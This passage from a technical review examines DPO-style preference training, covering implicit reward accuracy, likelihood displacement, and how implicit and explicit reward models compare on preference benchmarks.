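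For DPO and SLiC, implicit reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both. Among IPO models of the same size, the two had no discernible relationship. Training loss predicted win rate just as poorly.

Win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model, as measured by KL divergence. Runs with a weak penalty often reached their best win rate after training on a quarter of the data. This resembles the pattern in Chen and colleagues' first test, although the distance measure and task are different.

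### Online and offline training with the same loss

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, found a sharper contrast. They trained policies with the IPO loss, both offline and online, on summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat tasks. Offline training used a fixed set of preference pairs. In online training, the current policy kept generating new pairs of answers, and a preference model trained on the same fixed set chose between them.

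Most of the policies had 770 million parameters. A preference model with 11 billion parameters replaced human annotators. It labelled the fixed pairs and later judged whether the policies' answers to 2,048 prompts were better than those of a strong baseline policy. Because the same model did both, a difference between the preferences used for labelling and those used for evaluation can't explain the results.

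The online policies reached a higher peak win rate than the offline policies on all four tasks, with the clearest lead on summarisation and helpfulness. But their accuracy at classifying the fixed pairs stayed around 50% or slightly below, while the offline policies reached 60% to 70%. Among the offline policies alone, accuracy and win rate had little correlation.

These percentages are higher than the scores below 60% that Chen and colleagues found for most released models, but the two sets of figures are compatible because they measure different things. According to an appendix, Tang and colleagues took the policy's log-ratio for the two answers and subtracted the log-ratio of the fine-tuned model that training started from. They used this difference to estimate implicit reward accuracy on 256 pairs from the training data. Chen and colleagues measured the policy's own ranking, mostly on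 data that the models had not trained on.

For the same reason, the experiment doesn't test whether models that rank answers more accurately also write better ones. An online policy with an implicit reward accuracy of 50% has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one in only half of the dataset's pairs, so it may rank those answers about as accurately as the model it started from.

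### Why the two abilities should agree in theory

In theory, these methods should improve classification and writing together. Tang and colleagues show that if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the dataset covers every possible answer, a policy that minimises the IPO loss exactly has an implicit reward accuracy of 100%. The same argument works for DPO, so a policy that writes as well as its objective allows would also be a perfect classifier.

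The trained policies were evidently far from this optimum. Tang and colleagues tested each policy on pairs of its own answers, and none ranked them significantly better than chance, including the online policies, which wrote the best answers. These pairs are probably harder to classify than the dataset's pairs, since two answers from one model are often similar in quality. Even so, a policy can learn to write considerably better answers without its implicit reward becoming useful for ranking them.

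Better answers in the training data did not close the gap. Tang and colleagues had a fully trained online policy write both answers in each pair, and the 11-billion-parameter model labelled the pairs. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the starting model, even though the answers were much better than that model could write. Results were better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model.

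Most of the gap also remained when Tang and colleagues shuffled the pairs used in online training and trained on them offline, on every task except general chat. The order seems to matter because each online pair compares answers that the policy is likely to write at that moment. Correcting a preference between two such answers changes what the policy writes, while correcting one between answers it would never write affects its text only indirectly. Iterative DPO collects new answers between rounds of training for the same reason.

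### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss constrains only the gap between two answers, so both can lose probability during training. Tang and colleagues observed this with IPO. The preferred answers lost probability in every setting, most steeply in offline training, where classification was most accurate.

The lost probability must go to other answers, which may be better or worse than the ones in the data. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred answers' average log-probability. They consider it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite.

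They produced catastrophic displacement in a very simple setting. Each run used one prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and two one-word answers. They fine-tuned the model on the preferred answer, then applied DPO. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. Because "No" was already more likely than "Never" before DPO and training widened the gap, both accuracies would count such a pair as correct, even though the model's most likely answer could now be "Yes".

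The cause lies in the step from the model's hidden vector $h$ to token probabilities. Each token $z$ has its own vector $W_z$, and a higher product with $h$ means a higher probability. For two one-token answers, the policy's lead for the preferred one is

$$\delta=\langle W_{y_w}-W_{y_l},\,h\rangle.$$

A training step that increases this lead moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$. The score of any other token $z$ then changes in proportion to $\langle W_z,\,W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle$.

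As a simplified example, suppose each vector is a single number for how negative a word is: 2 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves $h$ in the direction $1-2=-1$. A step of size 1 lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, but raises the score of "Yes" by 1. The score of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", which reduces the loss, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both.

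For longer answers, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden vectors across each answer and compare the two sums to get a similarity score. The more similar the two answers are by this measure, the more probability the preferred one tends to lose. Their analysis makes the simplifying assumption that the hidden vectors can be trained freely, but the score did identify the pairs that contributed most to displacement in real datasets.

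Displacement also affected full-length text. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on the safety benchmark SORRY-Bench fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the training pairs whose two answers were most similar prevented this, and worked better than adding a loss term that raises the probability of the preferred answer.

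### When a falling probability is harmless

A preferred answer can lose probability while the model's writing improves. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues give a reason to expect this when the reference model has been fine-tuned on the preferred answers. Those answers then resemble samples from the reference model, so their average log-ratio is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

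This quantity is zero at the start of training and negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. Any substantial change to the policy therefore lowers the preferred answers' average log-probability, even if the change improves its writing. In their summarisation runs, the win rate first rose as this average fell, then declined once it had fallen further.

The DPO loss does little to determine how a model distributes probability among answers. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with three possible answers and two contradictory labels, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other the reverse. With a uniform reference model, the loss is lowest whenever the first two answers are equally probable. Each could have a probability of one half, or both could be close to zero, with almost all the probability on the third answer, which never appeared in the data.

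Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. RLHF's penalty covers every possible answer, but they show that DPO's loss also follows from a modified objective whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. If at least one answer outside the dataset earns as high a reward as those inside it, the probability of every dataset answer at the modified objective's optimum is at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its reference probability. The loss is therefore compatible with this displacement, but the result does not show that training will reach that optimum.

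Pipano and colleagues' alternative to DPO, SquaredPO, uses a penalty whose minimum lies at the reference probability instead of at $1/e$ of it. It divides $\beta$ by the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for each answer, so the effective $\beta$ grows when an answer loses probability. They report less displacement than with DPO and competitive performance on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If displacement were the main obstacle to good writing, reducing it would probably have produced a clearer gain.

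The harm probably depends on the task. A chat prompt has many good answers, so probability that leaves one can easily move to another. Mathematics problems have few correct answers, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses this to explain earlier findings that DPO often weakens mathematical reasoning. Lin and Han observed a milder version of the problem in their maths experiment, where the implicit reward of rejected solutions fell sharply under DPO while that of correct solutions stopped growing. They replaced the comparison with two separate terms, one to raise the reward of the correct solution and one to lower that of the wrong one, and report larger gains in reasoning than with DPO.

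The probability may also go to the outputs that were already most likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows this "squeezing" in Pythia-410M, where both answers in a pair became less likely while high-confidence outputs became more likely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) suggests that squeezing could help on tasks that extract facts from a text, if the most likely tokens are the correct ones.

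### The reward-generation gap

Another possible reason for the mismatch is that an answer's score is a sum over all its tokens, whereas a model writes them in order. A poor opening can spoil everything that follows, but the loss gives the opening no special weight. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, use the term "reward-generation gap" for the mismatch between what such losses optimise and how models produce text, and regard the neglect of early tokens as one cause.

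To measure how early an answer's quality is settled, researchers cut off 1,000 pairs of UltraFeedback answers at various points and had language models continue from the openings. A separate reward model scored the results. Completions of the preferred answers scored higher even when the openings were short, and the advantage grew more slowly as the openings got longer.

Their remedy, POET, cuts the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one before training. They compared it on a Mistral 7B model with two other methods. SamPO computes the reward from a random subset of tokens to reduce length bias, while D²PO gives early tokens more weight. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

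| Change to training | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 20.0% |
| SamPO | 22.4% | 19.6% |
| D²PO | 15.1% | 12.5% |
| POET | 24.7% | 24.2% |

Most of POET's 11.8-point gain over DPO probably comes from removing length differences. SamPO gains 9.5 points without favouring early tokens, while D²PO favours them and gains only 2.2. The SimPO result is better evidence for Xiao and colleagues' explanation, because POET adds 4.2 points even though SimPO already corrects for length and gains nothing from SamPO.

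Early tokens should matter most for safety, because the first few words often determine whether a model refuses. In a separate experiment, POET raised the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 45.2% to 82.1% for Mistral and from 78.3% to 87.3% for Llama 3 8B. POET helped less consistently with models that already had extensive instruction training. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 65.9% to 70.4% but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 36.3% to 29.1%. Xiao and colleagues warn that the method may not suit mathematical reasoning, where truncating an answer can remove the final result that made it better.

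## Implicit and explicit rewards trained on the same data and tested on new data

DPO produces a scoring function, the implicit reward, with no extra training. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, use it to label a model's own new answers for further rounds of DPO. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the gap between two answers' implicit rewards to choose training pairs.

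The implicit reward also indicates how well DPO has learned the preferences. Perfect training would make this reward rank every pair correctly, so each pair it ranks incorrectly is a sign that training was imperfect.

The main evidence on the implicit reward's accuracy comes from *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, in which Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained implicit and explicit reward models on the same preference data. The two did equally well on new pairs from the training dataset, but the implicit reward was about 3 percentage points less accurate on pairs from other datasets. This deficit is consistent, but the experiment leaves some doubt about its cause and practical importance.

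### Three models and six datasets

Lin and colleagues started from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and the fine-tuned Mistral-7B that was later trained with DPO to make Zephyr. For each combination of starting model and dataset, they trained an explicit reward model and a DPO model, with three random seeds. The datasets were UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena Conversations, in which visitors to a website voted for one of two chatbots' answers.

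They tested both rewards on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on five other datasets: the two not used to train that model, Nectar (chat answers ranked by GPT-4), WebGPT (long answers to questions from a Reddit forum) and a set of summaries. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over seeds. The last two columns are also averaged over the five other datasets.

| Model | Training data | Held-out, implicit | Held-out, explicit | Other data, implicit | Other data, explicit |
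|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 74.6 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
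| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

On held-out pairs, the implicit and explicit rewards are each more accurate in four rows and tie in one, and both average about 77%. On the other datasets, the explicit model is more accurate in all nine rows, averaging 66.3% against 63.5%. Accuracy therefore falls on unfamiliar data by about 10 points for the explicit models and about 13 for the implicit ones. Of the nine gaps, only the one for Gemma-7B trained on Arena is small enough to be due to the random seeds.

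Lin and colleagues report that, in individual runs, the explicit reward model beat the implicit one in 52.4% of the held-out comparisons and 95.2% of those on other data. These percentages correspond to 11 and 20 wins out of 21, although three models, three datasets and three seeds should give 27 comparisons. Twenty wins out of 21 would be very unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent, but they are far from independent because they share base models, training data and test data.

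A poorer fit to the training data can't explain why the implicit reward is less accurate on new datasets. With Gemma-7B trained on HH-RLHF, the implicit reward was 3.6 points more accurate than the explicit reward on held-out HH-RLHF pairs, but 2.0 points less accurate on other datasets. The same reversal occurred with both 7B models when they were trained on Arena.

The results don't obviously support Shi and colleagues' theory either, that DPO falls behind because it needs more data. Arena is the smallest of the three training sets, with 22,000 pairs against 115,000 for HH-RLHF and 340,000 for UltraFeedback. Yet training on Arena gave the implicit reward its smallest average deficit on other data, 2.0 points, and on held-out Arena pairs the implicit reward was ahead by 1.2 points on average. The datasets differ in much more than size, so this is only weak evidence against the theory.

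### Results for each test dataset

Lin and colleagues break the results down by test dataset for Gemma-2B. Each cell below gives the implicit reward's accuracy first and the explicit model's second, with held-out results in italics.

| Test data | Trained on Arena | Trained on HH-RLHF | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | *72.9 / 74.1* | 62.6 / 67.4 | 71.1 / 74.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 52.4 / 54.2 | *70.8 / 70.4* | 56.8 / 58.0 |
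| UltraFeedback | 67.0 / 66.2 | 60.1 / 63.9 | *74.2 / 77.7* |
| Nectar | 68.8 / 67.8 | 64.0 / 68.9 | 65.4 / 69.7 |
| WebGPT | 58.6 / 59.1 | 59.6 / 59.5 | 57.3 / 62.2 |
| Summaries | 55.2 / 58.7 | 56.5 / 55.2 | 60.6 / 62.5 |

The explicit model is ahead in 11 of the 15 comparisons on other data, a smaller share than 20 out of 21. Averaging over five datasets hides the exceptions. For the same model, the mean gap is 2.1 points here but 3.7 in the first table. For Arena training, it is 0.8 points here and 3.0 in the first table. Lin and colleagues don't explain the difference, which could arise if the breakdown covers only one seed.

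Some of the largest gaps are on Nectar, where the implicit reward trails the explicit reward by 5.0 points after training on HH-RLHF and by 4.3 after UltraFeedback. Nectar takes some of its prompts from those two datasets, so unfamiliar prompts may matter less than unfamiliar answers or a different annotator.

The change of annotator also makes the absolute scores hard to interpret. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and Nectar, while people labelled the other four datasets. Even a reward model that perfectly predicted one annotator's preferences would rank some responses differently from another annotator. This lowers the scores of both kinds of reward, so it doesn't by itself explain why one scores lower.

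Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward is 3 points less accurate on average and 7 at most. The average agrees with the first table, but neither table contains a gap of 7. The closest match is on RewardBench, a public collection of test pairs for reward models, where Gemma-2B trained on HH-RLHF scored 61.6% with the implicit reward and 68.5% with the explicit model. With UltraFeedback training the scores were 63.8% and 69.4%, but with Arena training the implicit reward scored higher, at 60.1% to 56.3%. RewardBench is small, and results for single categories vary widely. On easy chat pairs, for example, HH-RLHF training gave 66% with the implicit reward and 89% with the explicit model.

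### Changing only the prompts or only the answers

Switching datasets changes the questions, the models that wrote the answers and the annotators all at once, so Lin and colleagues ran two more controlled tests with Gemma-2B.

To change the prompts, they trained on human judgements of summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The same group of annotators had labelled both datasets. To change the answers, they trained on UltraFeedback and kept its validation prompts, but had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a Llama 3 8B trained with iterative DPO write new answers. GPT-4 then labelled the new pairs using UltraFeedback's procedure.

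The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit reward model in both tests. Lin and colleagues show these results only in a bar chart without exact numbers, so the two gaps in accuracy can't be compared precisely.

The answer test isolates a single change better than the prompt test does. Summaries of news articles and Reddit posts differ in vocabulary, tone and subject, so the prompt test changes the answers too. But the answer test may also make the pairs harder to rank, because UltraFeedback compares answers from many different models and the new pairs don't. Both tests use one small model, and in later experiments with other types of shift, the explicit model doesn't keep its advantage on all of them.

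### Two rounds of iterative DPO

Lin and colleagues tested whether the deficit matters for training by using each kind of reward to label data for iterative DPO. They trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback with DPO and separately trained an explicit reward model on the same pairs. In each later round, the current policy generated eight answers to every prompt in a new set. They scored these answers with the explicit model in one version of the experiment and with the implicit reward of the first DPO policy in the other. They then ran DPO with the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.

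The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval:

| Source of labels | Before DPO | After plain DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit model | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

Explicit labels added 3.8 points to plain DPO's win rate and implicit labels added 1.0, almost all of it in the first round. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1 point, which makes the gain from implicit labels hard to distinguish from zero. The 2.7-point advantage of explicit labels is probably real, but it comes from a single reported run with each kind of label on one 2-billion-parameter model.

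Training an explicit reward model takes a moderate amount of extra compute. Lin and colleagues put it at about 12 GPU-hours for a 2B model and 36 for a 7B model on UltraFeedback, roughly half of what their DPO runs took.

They also see their findings as support for reinforcement learning over plain DPO, but they didn't train a policy with reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues treat the accuracy of the two reward models and the quality of DPO and RLHF policies as related but distinct questions. The iterative experiment only partly addresses policy quality, since both versions used DPO to update the policy.

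### Separate tuning

Lin and colleagues searched for good training settings separately for each kind of reward model. They chose a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ and one epoch for the explicit models, and a learning rate of $1\times10^{-6}$, two epochs and $\beta=0.03$ for DPO. This is a reasonable way to compare two methods at their best, but they selected the settings by accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, and those settings may not be the best for data unlike UltraFeedback.

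The second epoch could be part of the problem, because a model that sees each pair twice is more likely to memorise details that don't carry over to new data. The best one-epoch DPO runs in the Gemma-7B search reached 80.0% on held-out pairs, only half a point below the two-epoch setting that Lin and colleagues chose. They don't report one-epoch results on other datasets. Held-out accuracy ranged from 78.1% to 80.5% across the twelve DPO settings in the search, a spread almost as large as the average deficit on unfamiliar data.

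A later comparison makes it less likely that tuning explains the whole deficit. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, started both kinds of model from the same checkpoint with the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size, and also found the explicit model more accurate on newly generated answers. Equal settings can still favour one method, since each may work best at a different learning rate. But the two comparisons have different weaknesses, and both found the explicit model more accurate.

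The original experiment covers only models of up to 7 billion parameters and English chat, instructions and summaries. Lin and colleagues list code, reasoning and other languages as open questions. They also note that their models' pretraining data isn't public and may have included some of the text meant to be unfamiliar. The deficit averaged 3.7 points for Gemma-2B, 1.4 for Gemma-7B and 3.2 for Mistral-7B, so it's unclear whether the deficit shrinks with model size.

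### A contrary result on a model's own answers

Chen, Liu and colleagues found the implicit reward more accurate than an explicit one when both were trained on UltraFeedback from the same fine-tuned Mistral-7B. They had GPT-4o choose the better answer in each of 500 pairs written by Zephyr-7B-beta, the DPO-trained version of that model. Zephyr's implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of the pairs, and the explicit reward model agreed on 62.4%. Another explicit model, trained on 555,000 pairs, agreed on 65.6%.

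This fits the view in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* that explicit reward models suffer from distributional shift while the implicit reward stays aligned with the policy. Lin and colleagues found the reverse on other people's data, but a model's own answers might be a special case.

However, the way Chen, Liu and colleagues selected the pairs probably helped the implicit reward. They drew the pairs from a training set built with that same reward, corrected for length. Zephyr had written 16 answers to each prompt, and the set contained the ones with the highest and lowest corrected reward, so the implicit reward had a wide margin on most of the pairs. Reward models are usually more reliable on such pairs, an advantage the explicit models did not have.

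Tang and colleagues' IPO policies, by contrast, did not rank their own answers significantly better than chance. A fair test would use random pairs of the policy's answers, or pairs chosen by each reward model in turn.

### What a difference of 3 points is worth

In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the average explicit reward model correctly ranks about 663 of 1,000 pairs from a dataset not used in training, and the average implicit one about 635. Whether this difference of 28 pairs matters depends on how closely a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained on its scores.

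In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used ten reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each trained with a different share of its labels flipped. They took each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, and compared the improvement from optimising a substitute with that from optimising the true reward.

The correlation between a substitute's accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 when the policy picked the best of several answers by reward and 0.64 when PPO trained the policy. Accuracy accounted for about 57% of the variation in outcomes in the first case and 41% in the second, and substitutes of similar accuracy often led to quite different policies. The flipped labels also made the substitutes vary widely in quality. Accuracy would probably predict the outcome less well among substitutes whose accuracies span only 3 points.

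Accuracy may still be the best simple measure available. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared several measures and found that accuracy on human preference data best predicted how much people liked the resulting models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on a benchmark can mislead when the policy's own answers differ substantially from the benchmark's. Wen and colleagues found that testing on the policy's own answers instead didn't consistently improve the prediction.

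The type of error may matter more than the number of errors. For Gemma-2B trained on UltraFeedback, accuracy on other datasets was 65.6% with the explicit reward model and 62.0% with the implicit reward. If the errors were random, correct labels would outnumber wrong ones by 31 per 100 pairs with the explicit model and 24 with the implicit reward, so the implicit training signal would be about a quarter weaker. In the iterative experiment, implicit labels produced a gain 72% smaller than explicit labels. Sampling noise could account for part of that difference, and so could systematic errors, which push the policy in one direction instead of cancelling out.

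A bias toward longer answers is a likely explanation for the small gain in Lin and colleagues' experiment. When Chen, Liu and colleagues labelled Zephyr's answers with the plain implicit reward, the winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. One round of DPO on these labels alone produced a similarly small gain, raising the length-controlled win rate from 12.7% to 13.3%. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward removed the bias, and the win rate then rose to 18.9%. Lin and colleagues describe no such correction, so training on their implicit labels may have mainly made Gemma-2B's answers longer, although explicit reward models can favour length too.

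## How DPO models score on public reward-model benchmarks

Lin and colleagues held the starting model and the preference data fixed in their comparison. Public benchmarks cover far more models, but most of them differ in training data, size and purpose. Explicit reward models lead the overall rankings, but on one benchmark DPO models scored higher than explicit reward models trained on the same data.

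### Scoring a DPO model as a reward model

RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, set the pattern for later benchmarks. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The reward model scores each answer separately, and the item counts as correct if the better answer scores higher, so guessing gives 50%. For a DPO model, the score is the implicit reward, which is computed by running the answer through both the trained policy and the reference model. The benchmark therefore measures implicit reward accuracy. The calculation doesn't need $\beta$, because multiplying both rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which is larger.

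Computing the implicit reward requires the right reference model, and some developers don't say which one they used. In the running example, DPO raised the preferred answer's log-probability from −120 to −115 and lowered the rejected answer's from −100 to −103, so the log-ratios are +5 and −3 and the pair counts as correct. If the benchmark instead uses a similar reference model that gives the answers −112 and −104, the log-ratios become −3 and +1 and the pair counts as wrong, although the substitute differs from the true reference by less than 0.1 nats per token. When Lambert and colleagues tried a similar but wrong reference model, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing.

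### Leaving the reference model out

When the reference model is unknown, a benchmark can compare the probabilities that the policy itself assigns to the two responses. This measures Chen and colleagues' ranking accuracy, so scoring a DPO model with and without its reference compares the accuracy of its implicit reward with its ranking accuracy on the same pairs. Lambert and colleagues did this for fourteen models, and all scored lower without the reference, by 4.5 to 18.0 points. The table shows four of these models and the average of all fourteen. The last four columns give the change in points on each main section of the benchmark.

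| Model | With reference | Without | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 82.2% | 64.2% | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
| Tülu-2-DPO-7B | 76.1% | 61.3% | −12.0 | −20.9 | −32.1 | +5.7 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 75.4% | 64.5% | −9.2 | −16.6 | −18.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 71.3% | 66.8% | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |
| Average of fourteen | 74.5% | 62.9% | −0.3 | −20.8 | −28.3 | +3.2 |

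Answer length probably isn't the main cause of the drop when a DPO model is scored without its reference model. Raw probability favours short answers, and Lambert and colleagues designed RewardBench so that the better answers are about as long as the worse ones or shorter. Length should therefore, if anything, raise the model's score.

Reasoning is the exception, with eleven of the fourteen models scoring higher without the reference model. Many of its examples pair correct code with a buggy version that differs by only a token or two. A language model may already assign a higher probability to the correct version before any preference training. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes that advantage from the score and leaves only what DPO changed.

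With the reference model, the three Qwen models scored only 54% to 62% on Chat, while the other eleven models scored 86% to 98%. Without it, the Qwen models' scores rose by 25 to 36 points. Qwen's developers had not documented which reference model they used, so the benchmark may have paired these models with the wrong one. However, the Qwen models scored 86% to 90% on Reasoning with the same reference, which is some evidence against that explanation.

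### Strong on new pairs, weak on old ones

RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs in its four main sections. Chat contains mostly easy comparisons between strong and weak models' answers, and Chat Hard contains trick questions and answers to subtly different instructions. Safety tests whether a model prefers refusals when requests are harmful but not when they are harmless. Reasoning covers mathematics and code. A fifth section, weighted half as much as each of the others, averages accuracy on four older preference test sets: two from Anthropic, one from Reddit and one of summaries. All figures in the table are percentages.

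| Model | Kind of reward | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Older sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-beta | Implicit | 95.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 77.9 | 52.2 |
| Tülu-2-DPO-7B | Implicit | 97.5 | 56.1 | 73.3 | 71.8 | 47.7 |
| Tülu-2-DPO-70B | Implicit | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Starling-RM-7B | Explicit | 98.0 | 45.6 | 85.8 | 58.0 | 67.9 |
| UltraRM-13B | Explicit | 96.4 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 62.4 | 72.9 |
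| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 96.9 | 58.1 | 87.1 | 77.0 | 75.3 |

On the main sections, the DPO models were competitive with many explicit reward models of the time. Even with the older sets included, Zephyr-7B-beta scored 71.8 overall, above UltraRM-13B's 68.2. But the best explicit model, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 89.0, well above the 76.1 of the much larger Tülu-2-DPO-70B. The DPO models also varied widely, and one based on a 12-billion-parameter Pythia scored 49.7, no better than guessing.

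DPO models trail explicit reward models by much more on the older sets. Tülu-2-DPO-70B ranked 51.6% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs and 45.4% of the Reddit pairs correctly, against 72.0% and 80.9% for RM-Mistral-7B. Lambert and colleagues do not settle on a cause. Some explicit models had an unfair advantage, since UltraRM's training data included the training portions of these datasets. Starling-RM-7B's did not, but it still scored 15 points above the best DPO model in the table.

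The implicit form of the reward probably accounts for only a small part of this gap. With matched training, Lin and colleagues found a difference of about 3 points on unfamiliar datasets, some of which are closely related to these older sets. A gap of 15 to 25 points between released models must come mostly from other differences, such as the preference data. Developers also usually trained DPO models for more than one epoch, while one epoch was standard for explicit reward models.

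### RM-Bench and models trained on the same data

RewardBench often pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's, so a reward model can score well by recognising the strong model's style. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench* to prevent this. GPT-4o wrote both answers in most pairs, and the worse one contains a subtle error. In one example, the only difference is that the worse answer says Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum entanglement instead of superposition.

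Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold type. Comparing every version of the better answer with every version of the worse one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The two answers have the same style in three of these comparisons, the better answer has the richer style in another three, and the worse answer has it in the remaining three.

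Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward using eight 13-billion-parameter models from the Tülu 2.5 series. For each of four preference datasets, they used one explicit reward model and one DPO model trained on that dataset. All the DPO models had Tülu 2 13B as their reference model. This comparison is much fairer than a leaderboard because the paired models have the same size and training data. The middle three columns of the table show accuracy in percent, with the explicit model first and the DPO model second.

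| Training data | All comparisons | Same style | Worse answer has richer style | DPO without reference, all comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 / 62.1 | 61.4 / 63.0 | 49.7 / 69.6 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 / 59.9 | 60.3 / 63.0 | 23.7 / 37.2 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 54.1 / 58.8 | 55.5 / 64.3 | 45.4 / 25.4 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2 / 57.5 | 54.2 / 60.2 | 15.5 / 29.5 | 47.8 |

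The DPO model scores higher on all four datasets, by 2.0 to 5.3 points overall. It also scores higher on all four when the styles match, which is the cleanest test of whether a reward model detects the error.

The results on misleading style are less consistent. DPO leads by 14 to 20 points on three datasets but trails by 20 on Nectar. A model can also score well on this test by preferring plain answers rather than by ignoring style. The DPO model trained on HH-RLHF seems to do this, since it scored 69.6% when the worse answer had the richer style but only 53.6% when the better answer did. The explicit model trained on the same data has the opposite preference.

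About 70% of DPO's average lead comes from the chat section, which has fewer than 200 prompts and where DPO is ahead by about 10 points. On mathematics and code, all eight models score between 47% and 55%, so those sections provide little evidence about which kind of reward is better. The explicit models may also have been weak. Another explicit 13B model in the series, trained on UltraFeedback, scored 47.8% overall, while the best explicit 8B model on the benchmark reached 70.1%.

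Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO does better because of the reference model, since accuracy falls by 6 to 14 points without it. That drop shows that the implicit reward depends on the reference model, as RewardBench had already found, but it doesn't explain why the complete implicit reward would beat an explicit one that has no reference model. I suspect the pairs favour DPO because its reward is a sum over tokens, which could help when the error is a single changed word.

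### RMGAP and requested styles

RM-Bench treats style as a distraction, whereas *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model can recognise the style a user asked for. Language models write four answers to a prompt about chat, writing, reasoning or safety, and the answers differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each answer, a language model then writes a new prompt that makes that answer the best of the four. For example, a short, formal definition of armed robbery goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one with a request for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases. The benchmark has 1,097 sets of four answers.

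In the pairwise test, the reward model must score the matching answer above one of the others, and random guessing is right 50% of the time. In the best-of-N test, it must score the matching answer above all three others, which lowers the rate for random guessing to 25%.

| Model | Kind of reward | Pairs | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
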